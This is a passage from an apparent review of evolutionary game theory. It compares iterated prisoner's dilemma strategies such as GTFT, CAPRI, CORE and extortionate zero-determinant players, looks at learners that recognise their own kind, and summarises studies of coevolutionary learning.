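Among N players using GTFT with q = 1/3, learners gain from defecting once they number more than 0.3N. Unconditional defectors out-earn the GTFT players only if they number more than 0.75(N − 2). In a population of two or three, a single unconditional defector is enough, so a mutant can invade without memory. A small population also gives a learner fewer GTFT players to learn from.

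Knight and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for every pair of strategies at each population size. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and players reproduced in proportion to their total payoff. The table ranks some of the strategies by how often a single copy took over.

| Invader | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 7 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 2 | 43 | 87 | 101 |
| Extortionate ZD strategy | 16 | 81 | 136 | 145 |
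| Generous ZD strategy | 112 | 92 | 82 | 70 |
| Program trained for high payoffs | 31 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

In a population of two, the invader never plays a copy of itself, so its success depends on earning more than its opponent. In larger populations, the best invaders cooperate with the residents and with one another. No memory-one strategy reached the top five in populations of more than three. The best of them, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), came tenth in populations of 14 and took over the population 19 per cent of the time.

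Learners can also lose their advantage in large populations. Among 1,000 players, they have to reach 300 copies before defection benefits them, and probing lowers their payoff until then. They break even at about one probing defection in 140 rounds, compared with one in 17 among 100 players. If recognition didn't reduce their payoff, a larger population would slightly improve their chances, from 2.7 to about 3.1 times those of a neutral mutant. Learners also avoid the problem if they out-earn the residents from the start, as they do against ALLC or against TFT players who make mistakes.

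### Whose payoffs players compare

Defecting against GTFT residents helps learners spread only because players copy whoever earns more in the same population. Learners would lose this advantage if players instead kept any strategy that earned at least 1.5 per round and otherwise tried another. When 31 learners start defecting, learners and residents both earn less than 1.5, so both would try another strategy.

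The advantage could also disappear if players compared their payoffs with those in other populations. When half the players are learners, the average payoff is 1.16. A neighbouring population of GTFT players would earn 2, so players who saw the difference would copy GTFT. Learners would again earn 2 after taking over completely, but they would first have to go through a period in which everyone earns less.

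### The recognition arms race

Adami and Hintze argued that players who recognise one another can exploit everyone else, but not for long, because their opponents will evolve to counteract the recognition. The simplest way to do this is to copy the recognition signal.

Suppose a population contains 50 learners, 49 ordinary GTFT players and one mimic, a GTFT player who can also give the learners' signal at no cost. Learners cooperate with the mimic and defect against the ordinary GTFT players. The mimic earns 2 from everyone, while learners average 1.51 and ordinary GTFT players 0.82, so mimics spread at the expense of both. Once mimics replace the ordinary GTFT players, the learners have nobody left to defect against, so everyone earns 2 and the learners are neutral again.

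A more aggressive mimic could give the signal and then defect, earning 3 per round from each learner until the learner noticed. Knight and colleagues tested two strategies that show why it matters to keep checking for defection. Collective Strategy and Handshake both open with cooperation and then defection, and cooperate with anyone who does the same. If the other player defects later, Collective Strategy goes back to defecting, but Handshake keeps cooperating. In populations of 14, no mutant replaced Collective Strategy in more than 8 per cent of runs, while one mutant replaced Handshake in 49 per cent. A mimic that defected after giving the signal would produce this result, although other weaknesses in Handshake could too.

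Short signals can also match by accident. Collective Strategy and Handshake cooperate with each other, and two older programs with similar openings cooperate with one of the trained programs. IP0's signal is much harder to copy because each move depends on the whole history of the game, so a memory-one player can't reproduce it. A player with a longer memory could if it made the same calculations, but it would then have most of what it needed to be a learner.

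The simulations by Lee and colleagues could not show an arms race, because they contained only two types of player and no mutation. A mix of resident strategies might have misled IP0 even if no resident copied it, since IP0 combines its observations of all residents. If half the residents use ALLC and half use TFT, their combined record looks like GTFT with q = 1/2. The best reply to GTFT is to cooperate, but a learner would earn more by defecting against the ALLC players and cooperating with the TFT players. Frequent mutation, which helps cooperation evolve, would keep producing such mixtures.

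Mistakes interfere with signals too. In Knight and colleagues' experiment, the two programs trained without noise developed a handshake, and the third, trained with 1 per cent noise, did not. Three programs are too few to show that noise caused the difference, and the programs also differed in size, but Knight and colleagues expect handshakes to become less reliable as noise increases. IP0 handles mistakes better because it uses all the evidence and doesn't reject a player after one wrong move.

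### Other learners and trained strategies

IP0 combines learning with recognition and a count of its own kind. Other designs help to show which of these a successful invader needs.

Wakano and Yamamura (2001), in *A simple learning strategy that realizes robust cooperation better than Pavlov in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a much simpler learner ("Pavlov" is another name for WSLS). Its only memory is an internal state that determines its next move, which it adjusts after each round according to whether its payoff was above or below a fixed aspiration level. The learner's cooperative form was not evolutionarily stable when it registered only whether a payoff was good or bad. When the adjustment also depended on how far the payoff was from the aspiration level, some cooperative forms could invade ALLC, TFT and WSLS, and they then resisted invasion by those strategies and ALLD, even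 at high error rates.

This learner doesn't recognise its own kind or estimate how common its kind is, so learning can help a player invade some populations without doing either. But Wakano and Yamamura tested it against a few fixed strategies and variants of itself, not against a learner like IP0.

Knight and colleagues tested recognition without this kind of population-wide learning. Their 164 strategies did not include IP0. Of these, 88 could use the whole history of a match, but none carried information from one match to the next or had information about how common its own type was. The programs trained to earn high payoffs didn't develop handshakes. The programs that did develop them had started training as half of a population, where recognising a copy is useful immediately.

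In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) used learning to find a good strategy in advance. Their programs learned by trial and error which action brought the highest long-term reward after each possible pair of rounds. The 49 programs played 20-round games against one another and against 49 fixed opponents, which used seven strategies, including TFT, GTFT, WSLS and Grim. A program's reward depended on its own payoff, with a bonus if it earned at least as much as its opponent.

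The training produced a strategy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity (MTBR). An MTBR player copies the opponent's last move, with two exceptions. It cooperates after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection, and it overlooks the opponent's defection in the first round if it cooperated in that round.

Su and colleagues then put MTBR into a population of 7,500 with 15 other strategies, eight of them ZD strategies. MTBR took over, and average payoffs reached 2.938, compared with 2.900 in a population without it (mutual cooperation earns 3). GTFT with q = 0.3 and GradualTFT, which retaliates for longer after each new defection, lasted longest against it. MTBR also did well against more than 10,000 randomly chosen memory-one strategies. With 5 per cent noise, however, MTBR coexisted with GTFT.

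MTBR succeeds partly because every player in these games chose its first move at random. If one MTBR player starts with cooperation and the other with defection, both cooperate from the second round on, whereas two TFT players would keep alternating between cooperation and defection. A quick recovery from a bad start makes a noticeable difference in a 20-round game. In games of 1,000 rounds without noise, GTFT took over in about 10 per cent of runs and MTBR in the rest.

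MTBR stops learning when its training ends. It then applies the same rule, based on the last two rounds, against every opponent, so its results show the value of a slightly longer memory but provide little evidence about recognition. Su and colleagues did not test it against a learner that recognises its own kind.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, designed a strategy called coordinated reciprocity (CORE), which summarises the whole history in one number. The player keeps a count that starts at zero. It rises by one when both players make the same move, up to a fixed threshold, and falls by one when their moves differ, but never below zero. The player cooperates only when the count is at the threshold. If the moves differ in that round, the count returns to zero instead of falling by one.

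With a threshold of 1, CORE is WSLS. Higher thresholds make the punishment longer. An unconditional defector matches the CORE player's defections until the count reaches the threshold k, exploits it once and has to start again. The defector therefore receives b once every k + 1 rounds. This is no more than b − c per round if

k ≥ c/(b − c),

which is the condition that Zhang and colleagues derive for CORE to be a Nash equilibrium. At b/c = 1.2 the threshold must be at least 5. CORE also keeps defecting against ALLC unless mistakes bring their moves into line, so ALLC can't drift into a CORE population as it does with GTFT.

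At b/c = 1.2 and an error rate of 1 per cent, populations that could use any deterministic memory-one or memory-two strategy cooperated little. Adding CORE with a threshold of 8 or more increased cooperation sharply, even though it was one of more than 65,000 strategies. With lower thresholds, CORE lost to ALLD in one comparison and to a strategy that cooperates only if the players' moves matched in each of the last five rounds. Cumulative reciprocity (CURE), which compares the two players' total defections, also slightly outperformed CORE in direct competition. But ALLC can drift into a CURE population, and CORE can then take over.

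CORE also did better than more than 200 strategies from a public software library when b was at least 1.4 times c. Some of these were handshake strategies, which recognise their own kind, but none estimated how common its kind was and changed its behaviour accordingly.

### What better residents could do

A resident that wants to keep learners out can make defection less profitable, recover from its own mistakes faster, or both. CAPRI, one of the memory-three strategies in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that are both partners and rivals, does both. Its rules are:

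- Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
- After defecting by mistake, accept one defection in return and keep cooperating.
- Punish a defection from mutual cooperation once, then cooperate again.
- If either player cooperates during mutual defection, take the opportunity to restore cooperation.
- In all other cases, defect.

With a third round of memory, the CAPRI player can tell who defected first. Suppose an opponent defects, accepts one defection in return, and then defects again. In the last two rounds, the CAPRI player defected and then cooperated, while the opponent cooperated and then defected. These two rounds would look the same if the CAPRI player had made the first mistake and the opponent had punished it. A player who remembered only two rounds would have to cooperate in both cases, so the opponent could defect twice for every punishment.

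CAPRI was the most common single strategy in simulations with reactive strategies and an earlier two-round strategy that is also both partner and rival. This held across nearly all the population sizes, error rates and benefit-to-cost ratios in the study. The study also proves that no mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N in a CAPRI population of any size. Like Stewart and Plotkin's proof, this one doesn't cover a learner that changes its behaviour as its numbers grow, and the simulations didn't include one.

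Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, asked how forgiving a partner can be if it remembers several of the opponent's moves. A player who remembers two moves needs three probabilities besides always cooperating after two cooperative moves. Let pCD and pDC be the probabilities of cooperating after one defection, depending on its position, and pDD the probability after two. The strategy is a partner if

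(pCD + pDC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and pDD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The first condition covers an opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection. Over two rounds it earns b(pCD + pDC) − c, which must not exceed 2(b − c). The second covers an opponent that always defects. No other opponent needs checking, even one with a longer memory. If a player remembers n moves and responds only to the number of defections among them, each defection must lower its chance of cooperating by c/(nb). (Unlike the definition used earlier, theirs allows exact equality.)

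At this limit, a longer memory spreads the punishment over more rounds without increasing the total. An opponent that defects once gains c and then loses c/n in each of the next n rounds, so probing does not change its total payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues found in simulations with one to three rounds of memory that evolution strongly favours partners. However, these strategies respond to every opponent by the same rule, and the simulations did not test them against learners that recognise their own kind.

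The next table applies the worked example to these residents. It assumes 100 players, b = 3, c = 1, a selection strength of 1, endless games without mistakes, and free recognition. These are new calculations, not results from the papers.

| Residents | Learner's and resident's payoffs if the learner always defects | Share of learners above which defection is better | Fixation relative to neutral |
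|---|---|---|---|
| Two-move partner at its limit, pCD = pDC = 5/6, pDD = 2/3 | 2 and −0.67 | 0% | 13 |
| MTBR | 1 and −0.33 | 30% | 2.7 |
| CORE with a threshold of 8 | 0.33 and −0.11 | 44% | 2.0 |
| CAPRI | 0 and 0 | 50% | 1.8 |

MTBR cooperates with a constant defector in one round out of three, so it is as vulnerable as GTFT with q = 1/3. CORE and CAPRI are less vulnerable because defectors gain less from them, but learners still have an advantage over a neutral mutant.

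Giving residents a longer memory can't raise the learners' threshold above one half. A player that always defects earns at least P, and its opponent earns at most P. If learners earn R against each other, and residents do too, then learners who always defect against residents must earn more than residents once learners are the majority. This holds for any resident that cooperates fully with other residents and with learners while learners are rare.

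Recognition lowers a learner's payoff more against CAPRI, however. A learner that defects once and accepts the punishment loses 2, twice as much as against GTFT with q = 1/3, and it must also reach a larger share of the population. With both effects included, a learner among 100 players breaks even at about one probing defection in 80 rounds, compared with one in 17 among GTFT players. CAPRI could therefore keep out a learner that probes as often as IP0, although nobody seems to have tested this.

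Longer memory may still help populations become cooperative in the first place. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for populations to cooperate more than half the time under weak selection, for any pattern of connections between players. If everyone in a population of 100 plays everyone else, and games are endless and free of errors, their formula gives a ratio of 5.3 for deterministic reactive strategies and 2.3 for deterministic memory-one strategies. Remembering two or three rounds lowers the required ratio further.

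The benefit of a longer memory, like the learner's advantage, depends on long relationships. In short games, players have too little history to use, so a longer memory promotes cooperation less effectively. When errors are common, strategies that respond only to the opponent's moves do better than those that use both players' moves. Sun and colleagues assume that each player uses the same rule with every neighbour, and leave learning strategies to future work.

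Residents can escape the limit of one half only by refusing to cooperate with learners while the learners are still rare, which requires a way to recognise their own kind. Collective Strategy has one, and it resisted invasion better than any other strategy that Knight and colleagues tested. Learners in such a population would earn almost nothing from the residents, who would keep earning R from one another. But this defence works only if others can't copy the signal that residents use to recognise each other, and Collective Strategy's signal is only two moves long.

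## What happens when every player learns?

The information player IP0 learns who its opponents are, but its rule for choosing a reply never changes. Another kind of learner uses a reactive or memory-one strategy and slowly adjusts its probabilities of cooperating to earn more, without trying to identify its opponents. Press and Dyson's "evolutionary player", which gave in to an extortioner, learned this way against an opponent whose strategy stayed fixed. If everyone learns this way, each adjustment changes what the others should do, and the result depends on how fast the players learn, whom they meet and which strategies they can use.

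### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with reactive strategies, setting b = 1 and c = 1/2. Each player started with random probabilities p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. At every step, all the players met in infinitely repeated games. Instead of copying others, each player then worked out which small change in its own p and q would raise its average payoff fastest. All the players made their changes at the same time, and each player's learning rate determined the size of its change.

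When every player had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up always defecting (ALLD). When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and earned close to the full reward from mutual cooperation.

Both populations initially became less cooperative. The average reciprocity in a random population is zero, which is below the c/b threshold, so p and q both fall at first, with p falling at between half and twice the rate of q.

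Once most players are close to ALLD, the direction of learning changes. Defectors rarely cooperate, so a player's response to cooperation (p) barely affects its payoff, while forgiving defection (q) lowers it a lot. In a population of only defectors, q would fall 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p has changed very little by this point, so it then stops forgiving defection but still returns cooperation. With equal learning rates, all the players change during the early phase, when p is falling too.

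Eventually every player's q reaches the minimum of 0.001. The population with equal rates then has the higher average p, but the other population has the higher maximum p, and a few players with a very high p can matter more than the average. An opponent's effect on a player's learning is proportional to 1/(1 − r₁r₂)², where r₁ and r₂ are their degrees of reciprocity. This factor is 1 against a defector and about 28 when both players have r = 0.9, because they keep responding to each other's moves for many rounds. Players close to TFT therefore have a strong incentive to return cooperation even more reliably, although most of their opponents defect. As they do, cooperating becomes profitable for the others too.

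Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether the distribution of p at this stage determines the outcome. The population with unequal learning rates still reached GTFT after they switched it to a low common rate, and the population with equal rates still reached ALLD after they switched it to unequal rates. Slow learners therefore affect the outcome by preserving high values of p during the initial collapse.

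In the main simulation, many players had gathered near TFT by step 4,500. By step 5,800, every player had the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41. Forgiveness then rose slowly towards the limit 1 − c/b, which was 1/2. One player repeatedly moved towards exploiting the others, and they responded by becoming slightly less forgiving. A much longer simulation of a sample of 125 players suggested that these fluctuations die out, although the sample had not reached GTFT exactly after ten billion steps.

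### What Wolfe and Plotkin proved

Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem concerns a population in which everyone has the minimum q. It gives one condition that guarantees ALLD and another that guarantees TFT as long as q stays at its minimum. Both guarantees hold for any mixture of learning rates.

The condition for TFT is that a player at ALLD would gain by raising p. This player has the least to gain from raising p, so if it benefits, everyone does. Each increase in p then strengthens the incentive for the next. If all players use either TFT or ALLD, and errors are very rare, the condition holds when the share of TFT players exceeds c/(2b − c), which is one third when b/c = 2 and one fifth when b/c = 3.

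The condition for ALLD is much stricter. Cooperating more must be unprofitable even if every opponent with r above c/b has the largest influence it could have on any player. A single TFT player among 2,499 defectors is enough to violate this condition.

Neither simulated population met either condition when its forgiveness first reached the minimum. The population with equal rates met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900, so the theorem confirms that it ends at ALLD. The other became more forgiving before it met the condition for TFT, so the evidence that it reaches GTFT comes from simulation.

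By the second theorem, if every player has the maximum p, they can all stop adjusting q only when everyone is at GTFT. If two players forgave different amounts and the more forgiving one had no reason to change, the less forgiving one would give more weight to highly reciprocal opponents and so would gain by forgiving more.

At GTFT, r equals c/b, so no opponent has a reason to change strategy. But if everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, cooperating less becomes profitable. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that players with equal learning rates then never return to GTFT, as long as that rate is at most (1 − c/b)²/b, which is 0.25 here.

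They also ran 500 simulations with equal rates and 500 with unequal rates, each with 250 players at GTFT. In each run they moved a random share of the players by up to 0.01 in random directions. With equal rates, no player ever returned to the maximum p. With unequal rates, every player returned to it in every run, whereas imitation and mutation often produce cycles.

Unequal learning rates don't guarantee cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, with 25 starting populations of each size. A higher ratio made cooperation more common, and a wider spread let it develop at somewhat lower ratios, but at some ratios no spread was enough. Chance had a large effect among 10 players, but among 1,000 there was a sharp boundary between the conditions that led to GTFT and those that led to ALLD.

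### One partner or many

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, every update depends on the whole population. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021), each player instead learned from one partner at a time. The 1,000 players used memory-one strategies and played for the conventional payoffs, in games that lasted 10,000 rounds on average. After each game, both players changed their strategies slightly to increase their payoff against that partner.

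When players kept the same partner throughout, average payoffs fell to slightly above 1, the payoff from mutual defection, though a few pairs learned to cooperate. When players met a new random partner before every update, average payoffs fell at first but rose to 3 as everyone learned to cooperate.

The starting strategies matter more than how much players cooperate at the start. A pair of ALLC players and a pair of TFT players both begin with full cooperation. Each ALLC player can gain by defecting, so both learn to defect, while the TFT players have no reason to change. A large population with random partners also has an advantage over most pairs, because it probably contains some players near TFT, and the others can learn to cooperate from them. Changing partners wouldn't help if everyone started at ALLD.

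All these players had the same learning rate, yet they settled near GTFT, which Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population failed to do. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the brief encounters, because learning from one random partner makes each update partly random. When they added a little randomness to their own players' updates, an equal-rate population also settled near GTFT. Among 1,000 isolated pairs with randomness in their updates, however, 98.9 per cent fell below 5 per cent cooperation.

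The randomness of individual encounters probably does not fully explain the contrast. Payoffs also rose almost to 3 when McAvoy and colleagues modelled an infinite population of reactive players, in which these random differences average out. The two studies used different payoffs, and McAvoy and colleagues usually started with more extreme strategies. Their usual starting distribution places about 4 per cent of reactive strategies within 0.1 of TFT in both probabilities, compared with 1 per cent in Wolfe and Plotkin's. But cooperation also emerged when they started with uniformly random memory-one strategies, so no single difference clearly explains the contrast.

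Random partners can also help players find more complicated arrangements. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, two players earn most by taking turns exploiting each other. Fixed pairs mostly learned to defect, but the mixed population learned to alternate and earned the maximum average of 4. Fixed pairs did better in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game where the players prefer different outcomes, because the best outcome requires the two players to settle into different roles, which is difficult when partners keep changing.

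### Why more options can hurt

Memory-one strategies include all reactive strategies, so the best memory-one strategy against any fixed opponent does at least as well as the best reactive one. A memory-one learner can lose this advantage when its opponent also learns.

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma game*, first compared a reactive learner and a memory-one learner against a fixed opponent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. The reactive learner improved faster because it had only two probabilities to adjust, but the memory-one learner ended with the higher payoff. They then had the two learners play each other from 10,000 random starting points, using the conventional payoffs. Some pairs learned to cooperate or defect together. In others, the reactive learner permanently exploited the memory-one learner,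 but the reverse never happened.

In these exploitative pairs, the reactive player always defects after its opponent defects and sometimes returns cooperation. The memory-one player defects after being exploited, always cooperates after exploiting the other player, and sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. Both players' probabilities of cooperating keep moving in a cycle. At its centre, the reactive player returns cooperation a quarter of the time, and the memory-one player cooperates after 60 per cent of mutual defections. The reactive player then earns 2.5 per round and the memory-one player earns 1, no more than from mutual defection.

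The memory-one player still has a reason to be generous. Cooperating after mutual defection earns it 0 instead of 1 in that round, but 5 instead of 1 in the next if the reactive player returns the cooperation. So it gains by cooperating more whenever the reactive player returns cooperation more than a quarter of the time. A reactive player couldn't be exploited in this way, because it can't forgive after mutual defection without also forgiving after being exploited.

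Fujimoto and Kaneko found that when a memory-one learner improves its reply to an exploitative reactive player, the reactive player usually gains more than the learner does. They report this exploitation only in games where T + S > R + P. In the donation game the two sums are equal, and their learners ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

Yet a larger set of strategies can be a disadvantage even in the donation game. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, studied pairs in which each player could use only memory-one, only reactive or only unconditional strategies. Unconditional strategies cooperate with a fixed probability. At each step, one player considered a random strategy from its own set. The more this strategy would raise its payoff, the more likely the player was to adopt it. The table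 shows the row player's average payoff for b = 1, c = 0.6 and a selection strength of 10.

| Player's strategies | Against memory-one | Against reactive | Against unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-one | 0.154 | 0.106 | 0.047 |
| Reactive | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| Unconditional | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.066 |

Reactive players earn more than memory-one players against every type of opponent, so they take over if the more successful sets of strategies spread. They then earn 0.140 from one another, whereas memory-one players would earn 0.154 from one another. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma.

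Memory-one players are at a disadvantage because they search for strategies at random. When cooperation is difficult to sustain, a player often needs to switch quickly to a strategy that nearly always defects. The chance that all of a random strategy's cooperation probabilities are below 0.1 is one in 10 for an unconditional player, one in 100 for a reactive player and one in 10,000 for a memory-one player. Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by making the simpler players average four random numbers, so that extreme strategies became rare for them too. Memory-one players then did better than the simpler players.

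Stronger selection can also remove the disadvantage. At a selection strength of 1,000 and a cost of 0.1, memory-one players beat both other types, whereas at a strength of 1, where learning is mostly random, unconditional players do.

### Teaching an extortioner to be fair

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed the roles in Press and Dyson's test of extortion. Their extortioner adjusts its demand χ to raise its own payoff against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

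An opponent's strategy is called unbending if the extortioner's payoff falls whenever χ rises and does not depend on φ, the scaling number that an extortioner can choose without changing its line. The extortioner can then change its payoff only through χ, and earns most by lowering χ towards 1, where both players receive the same payoff.

Generous ZD strategies are unbending. Take the conventional payoffs and a generous player whose shortfall from 3 is always twice the extortioner's. The extortioner's surplus over 1 must also be χ times the generous player's. Both relations hold only where the two lines cross, which gives the extortioner

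(4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| Extortioner's χ | Its payoff against ALLC | Its payoff against the generous player | Generous player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

The extortioner gains by demanding more from ALLC, but demanding more from the generous player moves both players further from mutual cooperation. The generous player loses even more than the extortioner, so its resistance helps it only if the extortioner learns. Against an extortioner that kept χ at 3, the generous player would earn 1.40, while an ALLC player would earn 1.91.

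Chen and Fu found several other unbending strategies. One of them, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), was the most successful memory-one invader in Knight and colleagues' populations of 14 players. WSLS is unbending only in games where T + S is less than 2P. The conventional payoffs don't meet this condition, and raising χ from 1 to 2 increases an extortioner's payoff against WSLS from 2 to 2.25.

When T + S is less than 2P, an extortioner can earn less than its opponent. Its p2 and p3 then add up to more than 1, so it is no longer a rival. Chen and Fu use the example T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. An extortioner with χ = 2 earns −0.45 against WSLS, while the WSLS player earns −0.23. The extortioner's surplus is still twice its opponent's, but both are negative. At χ = 3, the extortioner earns −0.52 and the WSLS player earns −0.17. This can't happen in the donation game, where T + S is greater than 2P.

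Chen and Fu also considered a learner that could use any reactive strategy in the donation game. If b/c is above about 1.62, the learner's best reply to an unbending strategy with p1 = 1 and p3 = 0 is always to return cooperation. The learner may still get stuck at ALLD, depending on where it starts and which of these strategies it faces. Unbending ZD strategies always lead it away from defection.

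In practice, the unbending player might learn too. If it learned much faster than the extortioner, it could give in to extortion, as Press and Dyson's learner did. Chen and Fu found that both players can come to cooperate even when the unbending player learns quickly, as long as it keeps some of its unbending features.

### Learning within a game

The learners above change their strategies between games. A player can also use a fixed rule to change its probability of cooperating gradually within a game. *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) studies players whose rule uses the probability σ with which they last cooperated and the other player's last move. The rule doesn't use payoffs, so these players aren't trying to earn more.

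In learning tit-for-tat, for example, σ becomes (1 − η)σ + η after the other player cooperates and (1 − η)σ after it defects. A player with η = 0.1 who starts at σ = 1/2 cooperates with probability 0.17 after the other player defects ten times in a row. Five cooperative moves by the other player then raise that probability above 1/2.

Every memory-one strategy has a learning version, which replaces the player's own last move with σ. Its next probability of cooperating is

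σp1 + (1 − σ)p3 after the other player cooperates,

σp2 + (1 − σ)p4 after the other player defects.

McAvoy and Nowak proved that an opponent can produce every pair of average payoffs against the original strategy that it can produce against the learning version, and often more. So if the original enforces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, the learning version enforces it too. The two versions are identical for reactive strategies, because a reactive player's next move doesn't depend on its own last move.

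One of their examples, (0.99, 0.40, 0.01, 0.01) with the conventional payoffs, shows what the opponent loses. A player using the memory-one version tends to repeat its last move, so it cooperates and defects in long runs. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate during a run of cooperation and defect during a run of defection. Both players then average about 1.59 per round.

In the learning version, only the opponent's moves change σ, so whether the player cooperates in a particular round has no effect on what it does later. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which keeps σ at 1/2. The opponent then earns 1.5 and the learning player earns 4. The opponent's best payoff is only 0.09 lower than before, but the learning player's payoff more than doubles.

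An opponent that learns in small steps may not find this reply. McAvoy and Nowak point out that it would typically have to accept lower payoffs on the way to the best reply, so it could stop at a strategy that earns both players less.
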